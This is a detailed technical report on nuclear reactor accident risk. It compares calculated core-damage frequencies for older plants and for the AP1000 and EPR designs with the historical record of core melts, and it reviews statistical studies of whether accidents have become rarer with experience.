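The total rate is one core-damage accident in 100,000 years. Separate fuel supplies for the diesels would halve it. A third diesel on the same fuel would help much less, because bad fuel would still stop all three on one occasion in 1,000. An analyst who overlooked the fuel would calculate that the third diesel made a complete loss of diesel power 50 times less likely, but it would actually reduce the probability by less than a third.

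Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes 26 types of initiating event, 791 sequences that could end in core damage, and about 19,000 combinations of failures that could produce those sequences. Ten of the sequences account for 79% of the calculated risk. Common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several components, dominate the equipment failures, as expected in a plant with several copies of everything important.

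### The figures since 1975

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full assessment of this kind. Its analysts examined two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and calculated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the figure Weinberg used. In *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, the NRC reassessed both plants and assessed three others.

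| Calculation | Core damage per reactor-year | Equivalent to one in | Main causes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 years | Mainly failures inside the plant |
| NUREG-1150, 1990: Surry | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 25,000 years | Failures inside the plant, at power |
| NUREG-1150, 1990: Peach Bottom | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 220,000 years | Failures inside the plant, at power |
| Most American plants, according to the World Nuclear Association | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 years | Not specified |
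| EPR | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 million years | Failures and hazards inside and outside the plant, at power and shut down, without earthquakes |
| AP1000 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 million years | Failures inside the plant, at power, without fire, flood or earthquakes |

The EPR figure comes from EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the British version of the design, and the AP1000 figure from Westinghouse. The NRC's benchmark is one in 10,000, and the IAEA's target for future plants is one in 100,000. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the 94 reactors in the United States would have a core-damage accident about once every 210 years, compared with about once every 44,000 years at the AP1000's rate.

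Most American plants still have about the same calculated accident rate as the two plants assessed in 1975, even though their owners have made hundreds of improvements. Analysts have also found more ways for a reactor to fail, which raises the calculated rate without making any plant more dangerous. The two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

The two new designs' accident rates are also closer than they appear in the table, because the EPR's figure there covers more causes. The physicist M. V. Ramana cites vendors' estimates of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for the EPR and one in two million for the AP1000, according to a summary of his article in Nuclear Monitor's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*. This AP1000 rate is twice the one in the table, most likely because it includes fires, floods and accidents during shutdown.

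Numbers this small are easy to misread. Goldberg and Rosner, for example, give the EPR's frequency as 6 × 10⁻⁷ but convert it to one event in 15 to 20 million years, about ten times too long.

All these figures also have wide margins of error. For Surry, analysts in 1990 estimated a 90% range of roughly 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, a nearly 20-fold spread. That range covers only the uncertainty in the causes they included.

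### How the AP1000 and the EPR keep the core cool

Westinghouse reduced the AP1000's dependence on pumps and electricity by using passive safety systems, which rely on gravity, convection and stored pressure. Marcus and Levin describe these systems in the AP600, the smaller design that Westinghouse enlarged to make the AP1000.

If normal cooling stops but the pipes are intact, reactor water circulates by convection through a heat exchanger in a large tank of water inside the containment. If a pipe leaks, smaller tanks feed cold water into the reactor. Valves then open in stages to release steam and lower the pressure, so compressed gas can push in water from another set of tanks. Once the pressure is low enough, the large tank drains into the reactor by gravity. Steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment and runs back down to be reused. Water from a tank on top flows over the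 outside and carries the heat away.

The AP1000's emergency cooling system needs batteries to open its valves but no diesel generators. As a result, a loss of outside power contributes less than 1% of the reactor's calculated risk of core damage. In the American version of the EPR, which uses electric pumps, a loss of outside power is one of the largest contributors, according to Areva's *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*.

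Passive systems can still fail, as the Cato Institute article stresses. Water will not flow if a valve stays shut or debris blocks a strainer. In Westinghouse's results, the most important single fault is a blocked strainer on one of the tank's outlets, and eliminating it would cut the calculated frequency by about a fifth. The most important accident sequence starts with a break in one of the two pipes that deliver emergency water. The water on that side is wasted, and the core is damaged if the other side then fails.

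The AP1000's calculated accident frequency of one in four million years also depends on operators and ordinary equipment. When Westinghouse assumed that operators took none of the 30 actions in the model and that the instruments prompting them failed too, the frequency rose almost sixtyfold, to one in 71,000 years. Removing five ordinary back-up systems instead, including the diesel generators, raised it 31-fold. Westinghouse points out that even without operators the AP1000 does about as well as existing plants do with them. That is a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the original figure suggests.

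The EPR's designers kept electric pumps and added more back-ups. The reactor's four back-up cooling systems are in separate buildings, so a fire in one should leave the other three working. Two of the buildings are protected against an aircraft crash. The main diesel generators have fuel for 72 hours, a second group has enough for 24, and the batteries last 12.

The EPR has a core catcher beneath its reactor vessel, a structure that holds and cools molten fuel if it escapes. The AP1000 instead floods the space around the vessel to keep the fuel inside. Both features reduce the chance that a core melt leads to a large release, but not the chance of a melt. Westinghouse calculates that about 8% of AP1000 core-damage accidents would lead to a large release.

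### Experience, research and regulation

Westinghouse credits the passive systems with most of the AP1000's lower risk. The NRC certified the design in December 2005, more than twelve years before the first AP1000 produced electricity, so the original risk estimate could not have drawn on experience of running one. Westinghouse used 1,300 person-years of work and a $440 million design and testing programme. Its engineers repeatedly modelled the design's risks, looked for weaknesses and calculated how much fixing them would help. If the reactor performs as they calculated, research will deserve much of the credit.

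Operating experience helped designers decide what to change. In many older plants, the seals on the main pumps can leak if they lose their cooling, so the AP1000 has pumps without such seals. Older plants also need operators to carry out some emergency steps that the AP1000 performs automatically. Goldberg and Rosner write that manufacturers developed Generation III+ from the experience of American, Japanese and western European reactors. The EPR combines features of French and German plants. Risk analysts also use service records to estimate how often common parts fail.

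Some improvements came from accidents and attacks. The Cato Institute article traces the protection against a melted core to Chernobyl, although a few early reactors already had core catchers. It traces the stronger outer walls to the terrorist attacks of September 2001, which had nothing to do with running reactors.

Regulators made some of the work compulsory. The NRC's 1985 policy on severe accidents applied to future designs as well as existing plants. Later, companies seeking American certification for a new design had to submit a risk assessment specific to that design. European regulators increasingly expect large new reactors to have a core catcher or something similar.

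This evidence suggests that designers needed a fairly small amount of the world's operating experience, mainly the major accidents and the service records of common parts. Another thousand reactor-years of ordinary operation would have made estimates of valve and pump failure rates more precise, but would probably not have changed the AP1000's basic design. The evidence does not give a percentage for each cause.

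### Old plants with new equipment

A comparison between generations can also mislead because the older plants have changed. Marcus and Levin note that owners of Generation II reactors added some emergency systems as experience grew. American owners also made more than 500 improvements to Generation II plants after the 1985 policy, and bought portable pumps for them after Fukushima.

The Zion plant in Illinois shows how much a backfit can lower a reactor's calculated accident rate without changing its generation. NUREG-1150 first calculated a core damage frequency of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ for Zion, by far the highest of the five plants it studied. The same system cooled Zion's main pump seals and the emergency pumps that would replace any leaking water. If that system failed, the reactor could start losing water and have no means to replace it. The owner arranged another way to cool the emergency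 pumps and planned more heat-resistant seals, and the calculated frequency fell to about 6 × 10⁻⁵, less than a fifth of the first figure.

A reactor's generation doesn't reliably indicate its age. The first Generation III reactor started up in Japan in 1996, but Goldberg and Rosner's table lists 52 reactors under construction in November 2010, of which 36 were Generation II designs. Half of those were of a single Chinese type. An analyst who found fewer faults at newer plants would have to work out whether the reason was the design, the age of the equipment or the rules in force when the plants were built.

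### What the calculations leave out

Ramana and other critics argue that risk assessments understate the danger because analysts can include only the failures they have thought of. Ramana notes that before the Chernobyl disaster, the head of the IAEA's safety division called a serious loss-of-coolant accident "practically impossible" in that type of reactor.

Earthquakes are the largest known omission from the new reactors' figures. Westinghouse checked whether the AP1000 could survive ground motion about one and two-thirds times as strong as its design standard, which measures a safety margin but does not produce an accident frequency. EDF Energy left earthquakes out of the British EPR's total. It screened out some other external hazards and assessed the rest for a generic coastal or estuary site.

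NUREG-1150 calculated the earthquake risk at Surry as 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, depending on which of two sets of earthquake estimates it used. The higher figure was three times the risk from failures inside the plant.

Leaving a cause of core damage out of the calculation matters more when the rest of the risk is small. If every plant, old or new, had an additional 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage each year from a cause the analysts left out, an old plant's annual core damage frequency would rise from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁵, a minor correction. The AP1000's would rise from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to just over 10⁻⁵. The new reactor would then be about six times safer than the old one, instead of about 200 times.

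Some of the included causes are so rare that no one can check their calculated rates. In Westinghouse's model, the reactor vessel ruptures about once in 100 million reactor-years, a period nearly 5,000 times the world's entire operating experience. Analysts can only infer such a rate from the strength of the steel and the quality of manufacture and inspection. At Flamanville in France, questions arose about the steel in the top and bottom of an EPR's vessel after the manufacturer had forged those parts.

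A frequency per reactor also does not measure the risk that several reactors will fail together. Take a site with four reactors, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage a year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 6 in 10 billion. If a tenth of each reactor's risk comes from a flood that would damage all four cores, the chance is one in a million, more than 1,600 times as high. The average number of damaged cores per year is the same in both cases, so the usual figure does not reflect the added risk of a disaster like Fukushima.

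People and organizations are harder still to model. Westinghouse's analysts mostly considered whether trained operators would complete well-defined tasks under written procedures. The Three Mile Island operators cut back the emergency water, which was worse than omitting a task. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT whom Ramana cites, argues that treating an accident as a chain of events leaves out the feedback between people, equipment and management. Nuclear Monitor, an anti-nuclear publication, adds that the models omit complacency, corruption and lax regulation. TEPCO's delay in building flood defences at Fukushima was a failure of that kind, and analysts could not have predicted it from records of pump reliability.

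### How engineers defend the method

Westinghouse's analysts answer some of these doubts by pointing to their pessimistic assumptions. Where a pipe could break in several places, they usually assumed the worst location and size. They also ran 36 tests of how much the results depended on particular assumptions and components. When they assumed that every check valve (a valve that lets water flow in only one direction) was ten times less reliable, the calculated core damage frequency rose less than fourfold, to 8.8 × 10⁻⁷.

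These tests show that the result is not very sensitive to errors in many of the inputs, but they cannot show the effect of a cause missing from the model. For example, if the model omits earthquakes, pessimistic assumptions about pipe breaks do not correct for the omission.

The method's record as a design tool is better evidence for it. The 1975 analysts' warning about small leaks proved right at Three Mile Island four years later. At Zion, analysts used a risk model to find a shared weakness that the owner could correct before it caused an accident. For this purpose, the calculated total need not be accurate, as long as the analysts find the weak points and rank them roughly correctly. Regulators also require plants to meet engineering rules that don't depend on that total.

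The method is therefore more useful for improving a plant than for predicting how often it will melt down. Passive cooling should make a core melt less likely, including in some situations the analysts did not foresee, because it still works whatever cuts off the power. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Goldberg and Rosner, who were finishing their paper as the Fukushima accident unfolded, strongly urged the industry to recalculate core melt frequencies for both old and new reactors.

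### The newer reactors in service

About 40 Generation III and III+ reactors were in service or available for restart in 2026, less than a tenth of the world's total. The table lists the units of the main designs that had joined a grid by the end of 2025, with their approximate experience by the end of 2026.

| Design | Units | First connected to a grid | Reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR (Japan) | 4 | 1996 | 44 |
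| APR1400 (South Korea, United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 2016 | 45 |
| VVER-1200 and its successor (Russia, Belarus) | 7 | 2016 | 44 |
| AP1000 and an enlarged Chinese version (China, United States) | 7 | 2018 | 42 |
| EPR (China, Finland, France) | 4 | 2018 | 23 |
| Hualong One (China, Pakistan) | 8 | 2020 | 32 |
| Total | 38 | | 230 |

The ABWR figure counts operation only up to the long shutdowns that followed the Fukushima accident. Adding upgraded Russian and Chinese designs that some writers class as Generation III would bring the total to about 50 units. Without those designs, the newer reactors account for about 1% of the world's 20,900 reactor-years. That is far too little to test a claim of one accident in a million reactor-years, even if none of them has had core damage.

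The newer fleet is also growing slowly. According to GRS, a German reactor-safety research organization, only three reactors of any kind joined the grid in 2025, while seven closed.

There is less experience with Generation IV designs, and it is less encouraging. BMK counts about 14 such experimental and demonstration reactors that started up between the 1950s and 2010 and have since closed. In early 2024 it found three in commercial operation, all sodium-cooled reactors of a Soviet design, and six demonstration reactors, four of them in China.

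Several of the larger projects ran badly. Japan's Monju reactor had a sodium leak and a fire in 1995, a year after its first chain reaction, and did not restart until 2010. France's Superphénix, the largest fast reactor built by 2006, closed in 1997 after producing no electricity for most of the previous decade.

Reactors with coolants other than water have accidents of their own. For this reason, BMK calls it misleading to say, as advocates often do, that Generation IV reactors practically rule out the severe accidents that can happen in light-water reactors. A sodium-cooled reactor can work at low pressure, which removes one cause of burst pipes, but hot sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. Analysts can draw event trees for such a plant, but they have far fewer service records for estimating how often its parts will fail than they have for light-water reactors.

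## How often reactor cores have actually melted

Fuel has melted in more than a dozen reactors since the 1950s. Most of those reactors were experimental or melted only a small part of their fuel, so anyone calculating an accident rate for nuclear power has to decide which cases to count. Published counts range from three to eleven. Even by the lowest count, cores have melted more often than once in 20,000 reactor-years, the rate that analysts calculated for typical American plants.

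### Which melts count

After Fukushima, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, compiled one of the longer lists of core melts. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) reproduce it in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* with ten entries, one of which covers all three Fukushima reactors. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) counts eight commercial reactors. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) count five in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, and Rose and Sweeting (2018) count four accidents in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*.

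| Year | Reactor | Type | Purpose | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | EBR-I, United States | Fast breeder | Experiment | None of the four |
| 1957 | Windscale, Britain | Air-cooled, graphite | Weapons plutonium | None of the four |
| 1959 | Sodium Reactor Experiment, United States | Sodium-cooled, graphite | Experiment | Cochran |
| 1961 | SL-1, United States | Boiling-water | Army experiment | Cochran |
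| 1966 | Fermi 1, United States | Fast breeder | Demonstration | Cochran |
| 1967 | Chapelcross 2, Britain | Gas-cooled, graphite | Weapons plutonium and electricity | Cochran, Rose and Sweeting |
| 1969 | Lucens, Switzerland | Gas-cooled, heavy-water | Experiment | None of the four |
| 1969 | Saint-Laurent A-1, France | Gas-cooled, graphite | Electricity | Cochran, Raju |
| 1979 | Three Mile Island 2, United States | Pressurized-water | Electricity | All four |
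| 1980 | Saint-Laurent A-2, France | Gas-cooled, graphite | Electricity | Cochran, Raju |
| 1986 | Chernobyl 4, Soviet Union | RBMK | Electricity | All four |
| 1989 | Greifswald 5, East Germany | Pressurized-water | Electricity | Cochran, Raju |
| 2011 | Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2 and 3, Japan | Boiling-water | Electricity | All four |

Rose and Sweeting wanted to count only reactors that generated power. They excluded Windscale as a military reactor and Fermi 1 and Lucens as experimental ones, but kept Chapelcross, which also made plutonium for weapons. They took their accident data from two lists, one in *The Guardian* and one by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Both lists had the same eight core melts, and neither Saint-Laurent nor Greifswald was among them.

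The amount of melted fuel is a more consistent test. Wheatley and colleagues cite a common threshold of 1% of the core, above which fallout and acute health effects become possible. The melts at Saint-Laurent were far smaller. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) report in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* that 50 kilograms of fuel out of more than 100 tonnes melted there in 1969, and one channel out of more than 1,000 in 1980. They say that 10 to 30 fuel elements at Greifswald overheated without melting, although the World Nuclear Association calls that accident a partial core melt.

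A 1% threshold leaves three accidents, involving five reactors, and excludes Chapelcross, where a single fuel channel overheated. Counting any melted fuel in a power-producing reactor would add both Saint-Laurent melts to Rose and Sweeting's four, making six. Their count doesn't quite fit either rule, but it lies between the two results.

The melts and the operating time should also come from the same reactors. The IAEA's database of power reactors includes Fermi 1 and Lucens, so leaving out their melts while using the world total of reactor-years makes the industry look safer. Counting the melts at SL-1 and the Sodium Reactor Experiment, which are not in the database, makes it look more dangerous.

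All these lists may be missing Soviet accidents. Wheatley and colleagues label Beloyarsk 2 in 1977 and Chernobyl 1 in 1982 alongside Three Mile Island in their chart of accident severity. Both Soviet accidents damaged fuel, but neither is among Cochran's ten.

Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima once because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Raju counts it three times because the total operating years include those of each of the three reactors. Raju's count suits an owner who wants to know how often a reactor is lost, but counting Fukushima once is better for a government that wants to know how often to expect a meltdown somewhere.

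### The estimate from four melts

Rose and Sweeting treat core melts as random events that happen independently and at a constant rate. If each reactor has a probability p of melting in a year, and the world accumulates T reactor-years, the expected number of melts is λ = pT. The actual number varies by luck, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly x melts:

P(x) = e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!

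When λ is 4, for example, the chance of exactly four melts is about 20%. The chance of two or fewer is 24%, and the chance of seven or more is 11%. Equally safe fleets could therefore have very different records.

By the end of 2011 there had been four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years. The best estimate of the probability of a melt per reactor-year is therefore 4 / 14,766, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is one melt in about 3,700 reactor-years.

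To find the margin of error, Rose and Sweeting looked for the lowest and highest values of λ, the expected number of melts, that are reasonably compatible with the four that occurred. If λ were 1.09, the chance of four or more melts would be 2.5%. If it were 10.24, the chance of four or fewer would also be 2.5%. Dividing 14,766 reactor-years by these numbers gives a 95% confidence interval from one melt in 13,548 reactor-years to one in 1,442. At the central rate, 443 reactors would be expected to have about three melts in 25 years, with an interval from 0.8 to 7.7.

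People sometimes mistake the expected number of core melts for a probability. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque describe a French newspaper article from June 2011 that divided four destroyed reactors by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied that rate by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years. The result was 1.22, and the article concluded that an accident in Europe was a certainty. Under the Poisson model, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−λ), or about 70% when λ is 1.22. For France's 58 reactors, the same formula gives 39% rather than the article's figure of nearly 50%.

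Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also question the model's assumptions that the rate stays the same over time and that accidents in different years are independent. The first assumption implies that every reactor of the past 50 years was equally safe. The estimate of one in 3,700 is therefore an average over the industry's history, and would be the current rate only if safety had not changed.

### The estimate in 2026

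No power reactor's core has melted since Fukushima, and the world total should reach about 20,900 reactor-years by the end of 2026. With four melts, the average falls to one per 5,200 reactor-years or so. At the old rate, there would have been a 19% chance of no melts in those 15 years and an expected number of 1.7, so the absence of melts is not surprising in itself.

The table applies the same calculation to the other counts. All the rates are expressed as one melt in so many reactor-years.

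| Count | Melts | Rate as first published | Rate to the end of 2026 | 95% interval to the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association's "significant accidents" | 3 | Not given | 7,000 | 2,400 to 33,800 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 3,700 | 5,200 | 2,000 to 19,200 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 3,000 | 4,200 | 1,800 to 12,900 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 2,500 | 3,500 | 1,600 to 9,500 |
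| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 1,900 | 2,600 | 1,300 to 6,100 |
| Cochran's list | 10 | 1,450 | 2,100 | 1,100 to 4,400 |

The rate varies by a factor of a little over three depending on the definition used. When the count is small, chance adds more uncertainty than the definition does. With four melts, the upper end of the interval is more than nine times the lower end. The intervals for the two counts that include Fukushima as three melts are too narrow, because the Poisson model assumes that melts are independent and one tsunami caused all three.

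Cochran's own rate was higher still, at one core-damage accident in 1,309 years of operation, or eleven accidents in 14,400 reactor-years, according to a *New York Times* report reposted in *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns* (Fuller, 2011). He told a Senate committee in April 2011 that the worldwide rate was "far greater than what the NRC considers safe" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 112-909*). His rate is about eight times the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 reactor-years, while the rate based on the World Nuclear Association's 2026 count is less than twice the benchmark.

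### Expected and observed melts

A calculated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, typical of American plants, would produce about one melt in 20,900 reactor-years. The NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 would produce about two. For each rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of at least as many melts as actually occurred if every reactor in the world had that rate. Each row counts Fukushima once.

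| Accidents counted | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 9% |
| 4 | 16% | 2% |
| 6 | 2% | Less than 0.1% |

The world's record is therefore compatible with the NRC's benchmark if only the larger melts count. It is hard to reconcile with 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year unless the count is as low as three. But analysts calculated that figure for American plants, not for Chernobyl or the French gas-cooled reactors. By Rose and Sweeting's count, the United States had accumulated 3,731 reactor-years by the end of 2011, with one melt at a commercial plant. At 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 17%, so the American record alone doesn't refute the calculations.

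The gap between calculated and actual accident rates is wider for large releases of radioactive material than for core damage. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, used the highest of the usual calculated rates for light-water reactors, which are one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years and one large release per 100,000. At those rates, the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operating history should have produced about one core-damage event and 0.1 large releases. There were actually three to five core-damage events and two to four large releases, depending on how one counts Fukushima. They call the discrepancies worrisome but warn that such small numbers do not support broad conclusions.

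Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the large releases if Chernobyl is included. At a rate of one large release per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of two or more such accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is about 1%. But Chernobyl was not a light-water reactor and had no Western-style containment. Excluding it leaves only Fukushima, and the chance of at least one such accident is about 14%.

Sornette and colleagues tried to overcome the small number of core melts by including less serious events. They compared the costs of 99 nuclear accidents and incidents in Sovacool's database with a curve from the risk studies of the 1970s. Events costing more than a billion dollars had happened about 100 times as often as the curve predicted. The comparison covers many kinds of nuclear facility as well as power reactors, so it is weak evidence about core melts in particular. Two of these researchers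 later helped build the larger database by Wheatley and colleagues, who describe it as much higher in quality than Sovacool's.

### Raju's test of the vendors' figures

Raju's paper is about reactor designs that companies had offered to India. Areva had calculated a core damage frequency of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for the EPR. Westinghouse gave 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ for the AP1000. That figure covers more causes than its estimate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which counts only failures inside the plant while the reactor is at power. Officials of India's state nuclear company gave 10⁻⁷ for the Russian VVER reactors at Kudankulam.

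Raju asked how probable it was that the true accident rate was as low as these figures. The method is Bayesian: it starts with a spread of possible rates, all equally likely, and then gives more weight to those that fit the record better. If n melts have happened in T reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is no higher than a small claimed rate λ₀ is approximately

(λ₀T)^(n+1) / (n+1)!

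At the EPR's claimed rate, the 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012 would have been expected to produce 0.0108 core melts. Raju counts six if Fukushima is treated as one accident. The formula then gives a probability of 0.0108⁷ / 5,040, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Counting Fukushima as three accidents makes the probability even smaller.

Reactors may have become safer, so Raju repeated the test with an accident rate that falls exponentially as the industry gains experience:

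λ(t) = λᵢ × e^(−γt)

Here t is the industry's accumulated reactor-years, λᵢ is the initial accident rate and γ is the speed of improvement. Raju allowed the accident rate to fall by any factor up to 50 between the first commercial reactors and 2012, then calculated the probability that the 2012 rate was as low as claimed.

| Design | Claimed core damage frequency | Probability with a constant rate | Probability with improving safety |
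|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| AP1000 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| VVER at Kudankulam | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Allowing for improvement makes the EPR's figure millions of times more probable, but its probability is still only about one in 100 billion. Raju misdates Three Mile Island to 1977, but the error is too small to affect the conclusion.

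Raju also argues that the companies do not trust their own figures. Indian law capped compensation for an accident at about 25 billion rupees. At the accident rate claimed for Kudankulam, insuring a reactor for the whole amount should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, yet foreign suppliers resisted even partial liability. This is weaker evidence than the accident record, because a company could refuse a liability that might ruin it even if it thought an accident extremely unlikely. Raju notes that the damage from an accident could be a thousand times the cap and that a future government might ignore the cap.

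### Old reactors and new designs

Defenders of the vendors' figures can reply that the historical average comes almost entirely from older reactors. Wheatley and colleagues calculate an average of 3.3 melts per 10,000 reactor-years but say it does not apply to a specific site or to the present. The World Nuclear Association cites a 2010 report from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which found that the calculated frequency of a large release had fallen 1,600-fold between the first reactors as originally built and Generation III designs. If that is even roughly right, a poor average is to be expected from a fleet of mostly old plants and does not refute a low figure for a new one.

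Pooling the records of older plants is easier to defend. Wheatley and colleagues point out that most existing reactors belong to one generation, come from a few vendors and face similar hazards. The owner of a 1970s reactor therefore cannot easily dismiss the worldwide record as irrelevant.

Raju's check, which allows for improving safety, only partly answers the reply about new designs. It shows that steady improvement of up to 50-fold across the whole fleet would not bring the average reactor close to the vendors' figures, but the 50-fold limit largely determines that result. With six accidents and the full 50-fold improvement, the best-fitting accident rate falls from about one in 640 reactor-years at the start to one in 32,000 in 2012. The EPR's claimed rate is still 44 times lower. Raju set the limit because, without one, the calculation gives weight to the possibility that reactors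 were very dangerous in the past and improved rapidly just before 2012.

The check also assumes that all reactors operating at a given time are equally safe. The vendors claimed that a new design would be much safer than the old reactors running alongside it. No EPR or AP1000 had operated by 2012, so the accident record contained no direct evidence about either.

Raju also gives a method for a country whose reactors might be safer than the world average. The analyst assumes how much safer they are and adjusts the rest of the world's record by that factor. Assuming that French reactors are twice as safe, Raju finds a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ that the EPR's calculated rate of large releases is right. But the result depends heavily on the assumed factor. The same formula can be applied to the vendor's core damage frequency for the EPR, counting Fukushima as one accident. The vendor's figure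 then has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of being right if the design is assumed to be 100 times safer than average, and a 91% chance if it is assumed to be 1,000 times safer. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 1,600-fold improvement cannot be used to choose the factor, because it comes from the same kind of calculation that Raju is testing.

Raju's tiny probabilities therefore rule out the vendors' figures as a description of the reactors that have run, but the vendors had not claimed that they were one. The better reason to doubt the figures is still that analysts may have overlooked a common cause of failure. The tsunami disabled 12 of Fukushima Daiichi's 13 back-up diesel generators in one afternoon. Raju calculates that if each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

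## Whether accidents have become rarer with experience

Core melts have occurred on average about once in 5,200 reactor-years, but the rate may have fallen over time. Core melts are too rare to test this well, so most analysts also count less serious events. Their results then depend on who compiled the list of events and what they left out.

### Two lists of events

Rose and Sweeting tested for learning with two lists. They used the same Poisson model as for core melts, but with a rate that falls exponentially as the world's reactor-years accumulate, as in Raju's calculation. If β, the speed of learning, is zero, experience made no difference. The test's p-value is the chance that luck would produce a trend at least as strong if β were zero. Researchers usually take a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real trend.

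One list, from the British newspaper *The Guardian*, included 16 events related to power production at level 2 or higher on the International Nuclear Event Scale. Rose and Sweeting's best estimate was that the event rate fell from 0.0012 per reactor-year in 1956 to 0.0009 in 2011, but the p-value was 0.78, so they found no detectable learning.

The other list, Sovacool's, has 99 events and a much lower threshold. It includes accidents that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of property damage. For this list, Rose and Sweeting used a more flexible formula that allowed faster learning in the earliest years. The rate fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, and the p-value for the long-run decline was 0.029.

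World experience grew from 96 to 14,704 reactor-years over the same period, so the endpoints give a rough learning rate:

14,704 / 96 ≈ 153, or about 7.26 doublings

0.004 / 0.010 = 0.4

0.4^(1/7.26) ≈ 0.88

The rate of events fell by about 12% with each doubling of experience. Experience has grown thirtyfold since 1970, which at that pace would roughly halve the rate. But the fleet has grown fourfold, so the world would have about twice as many events a year as in 1970. To keep the yearly number constant, the rate would have had to fall by 26% with each doubling.

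The 12% per doubling is also an average. In Rose and Sweeting's formula, the long-run rate falls by the same proportion with every reactor-year, rather than with every doubling as in Wright's. Under their formula, the last doubling alone, from about 7,350 to 14,700 reactor-years, cut the rate by a third. The estimate is also uncertain, as their 95% range for β corresponds to a total fall of between 13% and 79%, or between 2% and 19% per doubling.

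The results from the two lists are compatible. The *Guardian* list has only 16 events, so the margin of error on its trend runs from a nearly fourfold increase in the rate to a fall of 84%. The decline that Rose and Sweeting found in Sovacool's list is well inside that range, so the *Guardian* list is too short to detect it.

The *Guardian* list is also missing early events, which makes a decline harder to detect. It has one event in 1957 and then none for 19 years, but the later database by Wheatley and colleagues has three level 4 events in that gap, at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and Leningrad in 1974 and 1975, as well as a level 3 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975. When Rose and Sweeting left out 1957, the rate appeared to rise instead of fall, though again not significantly.

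### Too many American events

A different problem with Sovacool's list is its disproportionate number of American accidents. After Rose and Sweeting removed five events unrelated to power generation, the United States had 54 of the remaining 94, but only a quarter of the world's reactor-years. At the rate of other countries, it would have had about 15. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants had accidents more often or Sovacool had found a larger share of them.

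Better reporting probably explains much of the difference. Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, found that more than half of the losses below $20 million on Sovacool's list were American. Typical small losses included a maintenance worker's fall through an unmarked manhole, which other countries might not have recorded as a nuclear accident. Language may also matter, because in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette searched for events with English keywords and used newspaper articles in English. India, where much of the press and government use English, has seven events in 357 reactor-years in Rose and Sweeting's table, a rate even higher than the American one.

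Over-reporting in one country can create a false trend if that country's share of the fleet changes. The number of American reactors has been stable since the late 1980s, while Asia's has grown. Suppose that safety never changes anywhere, and that American reactors always have 14.5 listed events per 1,000 reactor-years and all others have 3.6, as in Rose and Sweeting's table. If the American share of the fleet falls from a half to a quarter, the listed world rate falls by 30%, from about 9 to 6.3 per 1,000, without any learning.

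Reporting habits can change over time too. Hofert and Wüthrich noticed an unusually high number of American events in the years after Three Mile Island and suspected that people had started reporting more of them. If so, recorded events later declined partly because reporting returned to normal.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque call the nuclear part of Sovacool's list neither comprehensive nor representative, and point out that he compiled it to compare major accidents across energy industries, not to study reactors. Rose and Sweeting suspected that both lists were missing many events, because core melts made up an implausibly large share of the events listed. The *Guardian* list had less than four times as many events of all kinds as core melts. Yet between 1990 and 1992, the NRC received more than 6,600 reports of plants that had not operated as designed.

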